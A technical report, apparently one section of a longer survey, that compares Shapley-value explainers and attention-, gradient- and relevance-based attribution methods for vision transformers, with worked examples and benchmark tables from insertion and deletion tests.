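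This comparison overstates the explainer's advantage, because converged values are more accurate than the explainer's scores. To match the explainer's accuracy, KernelSHAP with paired sampling needs only 40,000 runs, or about four minutes per image at the speed given earlier. At that rate, it could explain about 290 images in 19 hours.

Checking the explainer against converged Shapley values for 100 images takes between 50 and 200 hours, several times as long as training it. A check on 20 images would take 10 to 40 hours, but its margins of error would be more than twice as wide. Including that smaller check raises the break-even point at equal accuracy to between 450 and 900 images.

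Beyond that point, the explainer's advantage grows quickly. The explainer scores all ten classes in about 10 milliseconds per image, so the 1,962 ImageNette test images take about 20 seconds. KernelSHAP would need more than five days to reach the same accuracy on those images. It is also too slow for a system that must show an explanation immediately after each prediction, even if the system handles few images.

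### Images unlike the training data

Theorem 1, the error bound from the previous section, applies to the average over images like those in training, so the explainer can still be badly wrong on a single image. For example, if the distance from the exact values is 0.05 for 99 images and 1.00 for the hundredth, the average is only about 0.06.

The risk is greatest for unfamiliar images, such as X-rays from a new type of machine, because training does not directly constrain the explainer's output for them. The explainer might give high scores to the part of the image where abnormalities usually appeared in training, even if the classifier is responding to something else. The efficiency correction would still make the scores add up to the right total, so the mistake would not be visible in the map.

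KernelSHAP doesn't have this weakness, because it runs the surrogate on partial versions of the actual image, and more runs reduce its error. But the surrogate can also fail on unfamiliar images, and both methods would then explain its faulty predictions.

The loss comparison that helps developers choose between explainers can also serve as a quick check on a single image. A user can apply KernelSHAP with 5,000 runs, then compare its loss with the explainer's on 2,000 newly drawn sets of patches. This takes less than a minute with ViT-Base. On familiar images, the explainer should usually have the lower loss, since KernelSHAP needs about 40,000 runs to match it. If KernelSHAP's loss is clearly lower, that suggests the explainer has failed on this image.

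### Training on noisy estimates

ViT Shapley uses a special loss to avoid the computation that exact training labels would require. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) show in *Stochastic Amortization* that an explainer can also learn from very rough labels with an ordinary regression loss. They run KernelSHAP briefly on each training image and train a network to predict the results.

The method works because the network cannot predict the random part of a label. Let a be the network's score for a patch and y its noisy label. Then

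average of (a − y)² = (a − average of y)² + variance of y.

The variance doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when a equals the average label. If the labels are unbiased, this average is the exact Shapley value.

In the example of the dog's ears, a single random order gives an ear a label of 0.80 or 0 with equal probability, although the correct value is 0.40. Training still favours the correct value, because predicting 0.40 gives an average squared error of 0.16, while predicting 0.50 gives 0.17.

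Bias doesn't average out. If every label were too high by 0.05, the network would learn 0.45, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Covert and colleagues express this as a bound:

√E ≤ √(L − N) + √B

E is the network's mean squared distance from the exact values, L is its loss on the noisy labels, and N is the variance of those labels. B is the mean squared distance between the labels' averages and the exact values. Perfect training reduces L to N but leaves E equal to B.

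Variance in the training labels mainly slows training. For a linear model, *Stochastic Amortization* proves that the upper bound on the remaining error rises with this variance and falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. Neural networks should behave similarly, although the proof doesn't cover them.

The experiments used ImageNette, a pretrained ViT-Base and one noisy label per image. With only one label per image, the network has to average out the noise across similar images. If it memorised its labels, it would reproduce their noise. The network's scores were much more accurate than the labels, even when each label came from only 512 KernelSHAP runs. Their error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 runs.

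KernelSHAP has a small bias that shrinks as the number of runs grows. Another estimator, SGD-Shapley, has a larger bias, and training on its labels gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

A further test gave both approaches the same amount of computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 runs per image, the default in its standard software for 196 features. The other approach used 2,257 runs per image to compute rough values as labels, and used the rest to train a network on them. The trained network had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage increased with size. Anyone who has computed rough values for a few hundred images can therefore improve them by training a network on them.

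With equal computation, stochastic amortization was about as accurate as FastSHAP, the training method behind ViT Shapley. Its advantage is that it accepts labels from any unbiased estimator, including new ones that need fewer runs. It also helped with Banzhaf values and LIME, though less reliably, because the scale of those scores varies more between images. The main practical difficulty is predicting how many runs each label needs. Very noisy labels may prevent the network from learning at all.

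### AutoGnothi: a small network beside the classifier

ViT Shapley requires three large networks during development: the classifier, the surrogate and the explainer. AutoGnothi, the method in *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), replaces the last two with small side networks attached to the original classifier, whose weights stay frozen.

For ViT-Base, a side network has as many transformer blocks as the classifier, but each of its tokens has 96 numbers instead of 768. After each classifier block, a small learned layer shortens the tokens and passes them to the matching side block. Information never flows back into the classifier, so its predictions don't change. Training also takes less computation because it doesn't require gradients for the classifier's weights.

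The procedure otherwise follows ViT Shapley. One side network, the surrogate, learns to predict from partial images. A second is trained with the same loss as before to output Shapley values. After training, a single pass through the classifier and the second side network produces both the prediction and the patch scores.

*Gnothi Seauton* compares this design with a fully fine-tuned ViT Shapley explainer for ViT-Base on ImageNette.

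| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights in the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Memory for training the explainer, one image at a time | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Operations for a prediction and explanation | 74.9 billion | 34.7 billion |
| Time for both | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.812 | 0.795 |

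AutoGnothi's savings are large, and its explanations are similar in quality to ViT Shapley's. Across six image classifiers and one text classifier, AutoGnothi had the better deletion score every time. ViT Shapley had the better insertion score on six of the seven, though the insertion scores always differed by less than 0.004.

These results don't prove that AutoGnothi's scores are closer to the exact Shapley values. *Gnothi Seauton* measures insertion and deletion with "the corresponding surrogate model". If this means that each explainer used its own surrogate, part of the difference may come from the surrogates. Under the bound in Theorem 1, a low loss implies a small error. The paper presents this as a guarantee that a side network can match a full explainer, but the bound doesn't establish that such a small network can reach a low loss.

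ViT Shapley's deletion score here is 0.812, whereas Covert and colleagues reported 0.691 for the same architecture and dataset. All the other explanation methods in both papers also scored worse in the later one, so the cause is probably a difference in the classifier or surrogate rather than a poorly trained explainer. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

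Two simpler ways to combine prediction and explanation in one network did worse. One kept the classifier frozen and trained only a new output head for the patch scores. Its deletion score was 0.141 worse, and the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. The other trained the whole network on both tasks. Its deletion score was 0.142 worse, and accuracy fell by 4 per cent. The two tasks often required conflicting updates to the shared weights.

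*Gnothi Seauton* freezes the classifier, so the predictions a user sees come from the original model. The Shapley values still describe the surrogate, though, so an angler's face could still get credit for a prediction of a fish. The paper's argument that freezing the classifier leaves no doubt about which model the scores explain is therefore not entirely right.

### Adding explanation by task arithmetic

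An organisation with many classifiers needs a lot of computation to train a new explainer for each one. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) train one model to explain its own predictions, then transfer this ability to other models by adding a difference between weights to their weights (*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*).

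Yoshikawa and colleagues' method works with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the class token's final vector with a text vector for each class name. They make the same comparison for each patch's final token and use training to turn the results into patch scores. The text vectors stay fixed, so classifiers for cars and for satellite photographs have the same set of trainable weights, even though their classes differ.

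They fine-tune two copies of CLIP on ImageNet, one for classification alone and one for both classification and explanation. The difference between the two sets of weights is the explainability vector. To give a third classifier the ability to explain, they calculate

new weights = classifier's weights + 0.7 × explainability vector.

The third classifier needs no explanation labels or further training. The factor of 0.7 is a compromise, because larger values tend to reduce classification accuracy.

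The training labels came from KernelSHAP with 500 runs per image, and each image had 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Yoshikawa and colleagues rescaled both the labels and the predictions to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so the resulting scores show the relative importance of patches but don't divide up the probability as Shapley values do.

The table gives averages over ten datasets, including traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Rank correlation measures agreement with KernelSHAP on the order of all patches. Top-ten overlap is the number of patches that appear in both top-ten lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

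| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without the vector | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.076 |
| Classifier with the vector | 0.886 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| ImageNet model that explains, used unchanged | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| Model trained on explanations for each dataset | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.328 |

Adding the vector gives most of the improvement from direct training and barely reduces accuracy. Agreement with KernelSHAP is still modest. An overlap of 0.279 means the two lists share four or five of their ten patches.

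Part of the disagreement comes from noise in KernelSHAP. When Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP with 500 new runs, the overlap with the original results was only 0.211. The modified classifier agreed with the original results better than the repeat did, probably because training had averaged out some of the noise. A short KernelSHAP run can therefore provide useful training labels but still be a poor standard for judging an explainer.

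A more serious doubt is that much of the improvement evidently comes from a general pattern that fits many images, perhaps a tendency for central patches to matter more. Yoshikawa and colleagues shuffled the explanation labels among the ImageNet images, so that most labels were paired with the wrong image, and calculated a new vector. It still produced 96 per cent of the original vector's gain in rank correlation. It produced only 57 per cent of the gain in identifying the single most important patch, so the original vector also carries some information about image content. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

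In tests that masked patches in order of their scores, the modified classifiers did at least as well as KernelSHAP with 500 runs in 36 of 40 comparisons. KernelSHAP is so noisy with this few runs that matching it is a low standard, but the classifiers' scores also beat random ones in all 40.

The ImageNet model, in the third row of the table, explained images from the other datasets almost as well as the classifiers with the added vector, even though its own classification accuracy was low. Training on a large and varied collection may therefore help an explainer work on new kinds of images. But the shuffling experiment suggests that some of this agreement reflects the same general pattern, which would fail on images where the important content is somewhere unusual.

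The transfer may not work equally well for every dataset and source model. Yoshikawa and colleagues used six measurements of the models, made without explanation labels, to predict the size of the improvement on new datasets. The predictions were quite accurate (a correlation of 0.92 for one error measure), but this result is based on only ten datasets and one source model. When they tried to make similar predictions for new source models, none of their 40 versions met their criteria.

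The largest image classifiers in these studies are versions of ViT-Large, which has about 300 million weights. AutoGnothi's savings matter most at this size. Training a full explainer for ViT-Large took 5,144 MB of memory even with one image at a time, compared with 1,286 MB for AutoGnothi's side network.

### Choosing a method

The choices below are based on the figures for ViT-Base. The limits on the number of images depend on the hardware and would change with a larger classifier or a faster sampling method.

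| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Up to a few dozen images, and the amounts matter | KernelSHAP with paired sampling, run until it converges |
| Up to a few hundred images, and approximate scores are enough | KernelSHAP with paired sampling and about 40,000 runs per image |
| Thousands of images, or explanations needed immediately | A trained explainer such as ViT Shapley |
| The same, but with little memory or a need for prediction and explanation in one pass | AutoGnothi |
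| Rough Shapley estimates already exist for several hundred images or more | Stochastic amortization |
| Many CLIP classifiers, and only the approximate ranking of patches matters | Task arithmetic |

The choice of method depends partly on access to the classifier's weights. AutoGnothi needs the tokens from every layer, and task arithmetic changes the classifier, which may be unacceptable once a model has passed a safety review. KernelSHAP, ViT Shapley and stochastic amortization need only predictions for partial images. If a commercial model returns only class probabilities, a user can train another vision transformer to imitate them and use it as the surrogate. The scores then describe the imitation, so the user needs to check that it matches the original.

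Users can also combine the methods. A hospital could run a trained explainer on every X-ray, then use KernelSHAP for the few cases where a decision depends on the explanation or where the short loss comparison shows that the explainer is inaccurate.

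## How attention rollout, GradCAM and relevance propagation score patches

The methods described so far all depend on predictions from partial images. Several other methods need less computation. They run the classifier once, on the complete image, and calculate patch scores from numbers inside the network. Some use only the attention weights. Others also use gradients, which measure how fast one of these numbers, such as the raw score for a class, changes when another changes slightly. One backward pass computes all the gradients for a class.

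These methods need no surrogate or explainer, and they don't require choosing how to hide a patch. But they never test what happens when a patch is missing, so their scores are only as good as the formula's description of how the network reaches its prediction.

### Last-layer attention and attention rollout

The simplest method averages the last layer's attention weights over its heads and takes the class token's row as the patch scores. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, found that a vision transformer's class token attended almost evenly to all patches in early layers and more selectively in later ones. But by the last layer, each patch's token also contains information from other patches, so a large weight doesn't show which patch the information came from.

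Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention tables of all heads to get one table, W.
2. Mix it half and half with the identity table I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.
3. Multiply the mixed tables across layers: rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.
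4. Take the class token's row of the result, without its own entry, as the patch scores.

Self-attention adds its result to the existing token, and the identity matrix represents that existing token. Attention rollout weights the two equally by convention, without measuring how much each contributes.

The following example uses a two-layer model with a class token and two patches, p1 and p2. Each row lists the weights for the class token, p1 and p2, in that order.

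| Layer and row | Attention weights | Mixed with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, p1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, p2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes rollout as a sum over paths. Information from p1 can reach the final class token through the class token, p1 or p2 in the middle, which gives

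0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.31.

The same sum for p2 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.255. The remaining 0.435 belongs to the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image.

Last-layer attention ranks p2 above p1, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Rollout ranks p1 first because the class token had already received a lot of information from p1 in the first layer. This lead depends partly on the identity matrix, without which the scores would be 0.44 for p1 and 0.42 for p2.

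Rollout leaves out most of the network, including the value vectors and the feed-forward layers (the small networks that process each token separately). Its formula doesn't depend on the class, so an image gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch of water that lowers the probability of "tractor" can score as highly as a wheel that raises it.

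Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text. In a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, they compared each word's score with the effect of blanking out that word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. The good agreement in one small text model is therefore weak support for using rollout on images.

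### Attention flow and the claim that it gives Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the mixed attention weights as pipe capacities. A patch's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry between that patch and the final class token. In the example, the narrower of the two pipes limits each path, so p1 scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45 and p2 scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.35. With more layers, paths share pipes, so finding the largest flow requires an optimisation algorithm.

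The computation for attention flow grows in proportion to L²n⁴ for L layers and n tokens, compared with Ln² for rollout. For ViT-Base, these are about 2 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10⁵. Covert and colleagues left attention flow out of their comparison because it takes so much computation.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow scores have a stronger theoretical basis than other uses of attention. They define a game in which the players are the tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the players present. They calculate the flow once for the whole network and claim that blocking one player removes only that player's share. If so, each player adds the same amount to every set it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

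Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, dispute the claim that players in the same layer don't affect one another. Their flows can share connections with limited capacity later in the network. Even in the two-patch example, p1 can carry 0.45 alone and p2 can carry 0.35 alone, but together they carry 0.70, not 0.80. The Shapley values of the total-flow game are therefore 0.40 and 0.30, which differ from the attention flow scores.

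Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, a correspondence they call trivial. Any list of scores can be the Shapley values of some game, because one can always define a game in which each player adds exactly its score. This includes rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that those cannot be Shapley values. Calling scores Shapley values therefore means little unless the game is specified.

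The attention flow game is a poor match for the game that ViT Shapley explains. Covert and colleagues object that it treats patches as additive and so cannot represent interactions between them. In such a game, each of a dog's ears would add the same amount whether or not the other was visible. The game also uses attention weights computed from the complete image, although masking a patch changes those weights.

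Each row of mixed weights sums to 1, so the total flow between the final class token and all the inputs, including the token's own starting vector, is always 1, whether the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 or 0.30. Total flow therefore doesn't reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that it does.

### GradCAM and the choice of layer

GradCAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for convolutional networks, uses gradients to make the map depend on the class. A layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with many numbers, called channels, at each position. Let F(i, k) be the value of channel k at position i, and let y be the raw score of the chosen class. GradCAM first gives each channel a weight,

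α(k) = average over positions i of ∂y / ∂F(i, k),

and then calculates the score of each position:

score(i) = ReLU( Σ α(k) × F(i, k) ).

The sum covers all channels, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the map shows evidence for the class but not against it.

GradCAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which makes sense in a convolutional network that pools positions equally before classifying. In a transformer, positions can have different roles. If a channel's gradient is 0.4 at one patch, −0.4 at another and zero elsewhere, its weight is zero, so the map ignores the channel even though it affects the prediction at both patches.

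A user must also choose which layer to examine. The final patch tokens don't work in a model that classifies from the class token. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that these tokens no longer affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero. Chefer and colleagues use the class token's attention weights in the last layer, with each head as a channel. Covert and colleagues used the normalised token vectors that enter the last self-attention layer, which gives 768 channels in ViT-Base, and also tried the attention weights.

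A simplified last layer shows how much this choice can matter. It has one head, and its attention weights stay fixed when the tokens change. Each patch adds its attention weight times its content value to the class score. The content value is what the patch would add if it received all the attention. Patch p1 has a weight of 0.6 and a content value of 1, and p2 has a weight of 0.2 and a content value of 4.

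| Layer that GradCAM examines | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Token vectors entering the layer | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Actual contribution to the class score** | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When GradCAM is applied to the attention weights, the gradients are the content values, 1 and 4. GradCAM replaces both with their average, 2.5, so the map follows the attention weights and ranks p1 first. When it is applied to the token vectors, it replaces the two attention weights with their average, 0.4, so the map follows content and exaggerates p2's lead. A published GradCAM map for a vision transformer is hard to interpret without the name of the layer.

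Chefer and colleagues found that GradCAM produced different maps for the two classes in images with two objects, which rollout cannot do. But on film reviews, GradCAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite class.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every output among the inputs that produced it. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the contributions in every layer as summing to the raw class score.

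For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the basic rule is

R(j) = Σ [ x(j) w(j, i) / Σ x(j′) w(j′, i) ] × R(i).

R(i) is the relevance of output i, x(j) is the value of input j, and w(j, i) is the weight between them. The outer sum covers all outputs and the inner sum all inputs. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 0.8, they receive relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.2.

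Transformers contain four operations that make this rule difficult to apply.

- **Skip connections** add a layer's result to the existing token. If the two parts are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and one unit of relevance becomes 101 and −100. The total is still 1, but the individual amounts are far too large to be useful.
- **Matrix products** multiply attention weights by value vectors, and both factors come from the image. Applied to each factor in turn, the rule returns the full relevance twice, so the total doubles.
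- **Softmax** has no exact division of its output among its inputs, because it produces positive weights even when every score is zero. For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The general form of the rule, which multiplies each input by its gradient and divides by the output, returns only 0.24 of each unit of relevance on the first weight.
- **Layer normalization** subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling every number in the token leaves the normalised values unchanged, so the inputs multiplied by their gradients sum to zero and the total relevance disappears.

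An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), avoided part of the problem because it used LRP to find which attention heads matter in a translation model and didn't need to carry relevance back to the input words. Later comparisons call this partial LRP and use the relevance of the last attention layer as a map.

### Combining relevance with attention gradients

Chefer and colleagues rescale relevance to restore conservation. After a matrix product, each factor keeps half of the relevance. After a skip connection, the two parts share it in proportion to the absolute values of their totals. If those totals are 101 and −100, the parts receive 0.502 and 0.498. This removes the extreme values but gives positive relevance to the part that counted against the class.

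The method then combines three kinds of information:

1. Set the relevance of the chosen class to 1 and of all other classes to 0, and propagate it back through the network.
2. For every attention weight in every head, multiply its relevance by the gradient of the class output with respect to that weight.
3. Replace negative products with zero, average over the heads, and add the identity.
4. Multiply the resulting tables across layers, as in rollout, and take the class token's row.

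In symbols, the table for one layer is

I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The gradients make the map depend on the class, and the relevance takes account of parts of the network that attention weights leave out. In tests with only the last layer's table, the maps got moderately worse. Chefer and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from combining relevance with gradients.

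Setting negative products to zero in each head before averaging can still misrepresent a patch. Suppose a patch's product is 0.04 in one head and −0.06 in another. The average is −0.01, but the method gives 0.02, so a patch that counts slightly against the class appears to support it, whereas its Shapley value could be negative.

Chefer and colleagues describe their maps as class-specific by design, unlike those of the original LRP, which were nearly the same for every class. But in experiments by Covert and colleagues, who list this method as LRP, the gradient-based methods often gave similar maps for different classes, even though their formulas include the class.

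### AttnLRP and later rules

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*, early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules inside the attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for the whole network and carries relevance back to the input. It gives each factor of a matrix product half of the relevance, passes relevance through layer normalization unchanged, and replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around the current scores. In the earlier softmax example, the missing 0.76 belongs to the constant term of that approximation, not to any patch.

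AttnLRP is also cheap. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the idea to forecasting models, writes the result as

relevance = input × modified gradient.

A single backward pass computes the modified gradient, using the new rules in place of the ordinary derivatives at attention, normalization and other nonlinear steps. A patch's score is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers in it, and can be positive or negative.

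Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a matrix product makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose the network multiplies three inputs and the result has a relevance of 1. If the code multiplies the first two inputs first, the third receives 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first input receives 1/2. The output is the same in both cases, and so are any scores based on removing inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies such disagreements between relevance scores and removal-based scores.

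*Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules that attribute relevance to a patch's position as well as its content. Each patch token enters the first layer as the sum of the patch's content and a position vector. If these contribute 3 and 1, a token with relevance 0.8 passes 0.6 to the content and 0.2 to the position. A map based on content alone would lose the 0.2. For a vision transformer, these rules could show whether a patch matters for its content or its position.

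Most versions of relevance propagation need a hand-written rule for each type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which is easier to apply because it works on the graph of elementary operations that software already builds to calculate gradients. It starts at the output and processes each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived. If an operation cannot yet divide its relevance, the program records the step and completes it later. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) covers a related task, scoring a network's internal components.

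None of these rules makes relevance equal to a Shapley value. Conservation resembles efficiency because both fix the total of the patch scores, but many different sets of scores add up to the same total. Relevance propagation divides the total using rules for each operation in the model, whereas Shapley values divide it using the model's predictions for all sets of visible patches.

### LeGrad

LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, uses gradients without relevance. At each layer, it applies the classifier to that layer's output to get a provisional class score. It then calculates the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention weights, replaces negative values with zero, and averages over heads and over the tokens that receive the information. Averaging the layers' maps gives the final map:

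LeGrad = average over layers of (attention gradient)⁺

with the averages within each layer left out of the formula for brevity.

LeGrad uses every layer, so it avoids GradCAM's need to choose one, but the provisional score from an early layer is not the prediction the user wants to explain. LeGrad also doesn't multiply the gradients by the attention weights. In the simplified last layer above, the gradients are 1 for p1 and 4 for p2, so p2 scores four times as high as p1, although their contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. A patch can therefore score highly because more attention to it would raise the class score, even if the network hardly attends to it.

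### Building Shapley games from attention

Eggen and colleagues try to combine the speed of attention methods with the properties of Shapley values. They start from a table M, calculated for one class:

M = average over layers and heads of (attention weight × gradient⁺).

The product estimates how much each attention link raises the class score. In the simplified layer, it gives the correct contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. The table needs one forward and one backward pass, and no further runs of the model. Eggen and colleagues use it to define three games:

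- In the class-token game, the value of a set is the sum of the class token's entries in M for the patches in that set.
- In the mutual game, the value is the sum over all pairs of patches in the set, counting attention in both directions.
- In the maximum game, each pair contributes only the larger of its two directions.

The class-token game is additive, so its Shapley values are just the entries in M, rescaled, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. The mutual game's Shapley values also have a simple formula, in which each patch receives half the value of every pair it belongs to, apart from a small correction for sets with a single patch.

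The maximum game's values can also be computed exactly for images. The maximum is taken within each pair, before the sum, so every pair has one fixed value that its two patches share equally. With 196 patches there are 19,110 pairs, and a computer can add up their values almost instantly. Eggen and colleagues, however, state that this game has no such shortcut. They expected only approximations to be feasible for images and estimate the values by sampling sets.

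They tested the three games on text but not on images. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in predicted probability when the highest-scoring words are masked, so higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews (IMDb) | News articles (AG News) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-token game | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Mutual game | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SHAP, based on masking words | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The class-token game did best of the three on all four text datasets and was competitive with SHAP. This supports multiplying attention by gradients, but not then computing Shapley values, because they make no difference in that game. Eggen and colleagues also found that scores from the attention games did not necessarily match Shapley values based on the model's predictions for the same text. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that attention carries most of the information that matters for the output.

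### What the methods require and what their scores mean

The table compares the information that each method needs and the kind of map it can produce.

| Method | Information needed | Depends on the class | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Attention weights in one layer | No | No |
| Attention rollout and attention flow | Attention weights in every layer | No | No |
| GradCAM | Values and gradients in one layer | Yes | No |
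| Chefer and colleagues' method | Relevance and attention gradients in every layer | Yes | No |
| AttnLRP | Modified gradients through the whole network | Yes | Yes |
| LeGrad | Attention gradients in every layer | Yes | No |
| Class-token game | Attention weights and gradients in every layer | Yes | No |
| ViT Shapley | A trained surrogate and explainer | Yes | Yes |

The scores also come in different units. Rollout divides a total of 1 among the patches and the class token, regardless of the prediction. LRP in its original form divides the raw class score, and ViT Shapley divides the difference in probability between the complete image and the fully hidden one. A rollout score of 0.31 therefore can't be compared with a Shapley value of 0.31, but the two methods' rankings of the patches can be compared.

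## Comparing the methods by removing and inserting patches

The methods often rank the patches of the same image differently, and nobody knows in advance which patches a trained classifier depends on. Researchers therefore usually compare the methods by hiding the patches that each one ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction falls.

Some studies compare the map with a person's outline of the object. Covert and colleagues decided against such tests because they check the map against what the model should depend on, and the model may depend on something else. If a classifier recognises a tench by the angler's hands, an accurate map would highlight the hands and fail the test.

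### Five tests

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the scores. For one image and one class, the deletion test has four steps:

1. Sort the patches from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the complete image and record the class probability.
3. Hide the patches one at a time in that order, recording the probability after each.
4. Plot the probability against the share of patches hidden, and measure the area under the curve.

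A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a low deletion score is better. The insertion test starts with every patch hidden and reveals them in the same order, so a high score is better. The three-patch game from the start of the report gives these results, with straight lines between the points of each curve:

| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
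|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.63 |
| C, B, A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.37 |

The order A, B, C does best on both tests, and it is also the order of the Shapley values. A random order has the same expected score on both, because reversing a random order gives another random order. Neither test can detect scores of the wrong size, since doubling A's score would leave the order unchanged.

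Sensitivity-n tests the size of the scores. For each of many random sets of n patches, it adds up the patches' scores and records how far the probability falls when those patches are hidden. The result is the correlation between the sums and the falls. Covert and colleagues used 1,000 random sets per image for each size from 14 to 182 patches, in steps of 14.

Faithfulness is calculated the same way, but with sets of all sizes mixed together. Every number of hidden patches from 0 to 196 is equally likely.

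ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests a ranking on a whole dataset. The experimenter blacks out the top-ranked patches in every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. Without retraining, the black squares themselves would cause errors, because the classifier wasn't trained on images that contain them.

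### The setup and RISE

Covert and colleagues trained ViT-Base classifiers on ImageNette, MURA and Pets. In most of their tests, they explained the true class for 1,000 test images per dataset (Pets has only 735). For MURA, they chose X-rays that the classifier labelled abnormal, since these matter more in practice.

The insertion and deletion curves use predictions from the surrogate, the copy of the classifier fine-tuned on partial images. An unmodified classifier could give misleading results. The brain-scan classifier that Sridhar and colleagues tested shifts its predictions towards "healthy" when patches are blacked out, so the probability of "tumour" would fall for almost any deletion order, and even a poor ranking of patches could look good.

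The comparison includes RISE, a removal-based method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. RISE hides random sets of patches and runs the classifier on each partial image. A patch's score is the average probability over the images in which it was visible. Covert and colleagues used 2,000 sets per image, with every possible set equally likely.

With enough sets, this gives the same ranking as the Banzhaf value, which is the average probability with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden. The average over all sets lies halfway between those two, so

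RISE score = average over all sets + half the Banzhaf value.

In the three-patch game, the average over all eight sets is 0.525, and the RISE scores are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.525 for C. The ranking is right, but C gets a large positive score although it never changes the probability.

The RISE scores are also noisy with 2,000 sets, because each patch is visible in only about 1,000 of them. If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.10 across those images, the typical error in a score is about 0.003. A difference of 0.004 between two patches' Banzhaf values would appear as a difference of only 0.002 in their RISE scores, so noise could easily reverse their order.

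RISE had a further disadvantage. Covert and colleagues computed its explanations by setting the pixels of hidden patches to zero, but they hid patches in the tests by masking attention. Its explanations were therefore based on a somewhat different game from the one used to score them.

### Results for the true class

| Method | ImageNette insertion (higher is better) | ImageNette deletion (lower is better) | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
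|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
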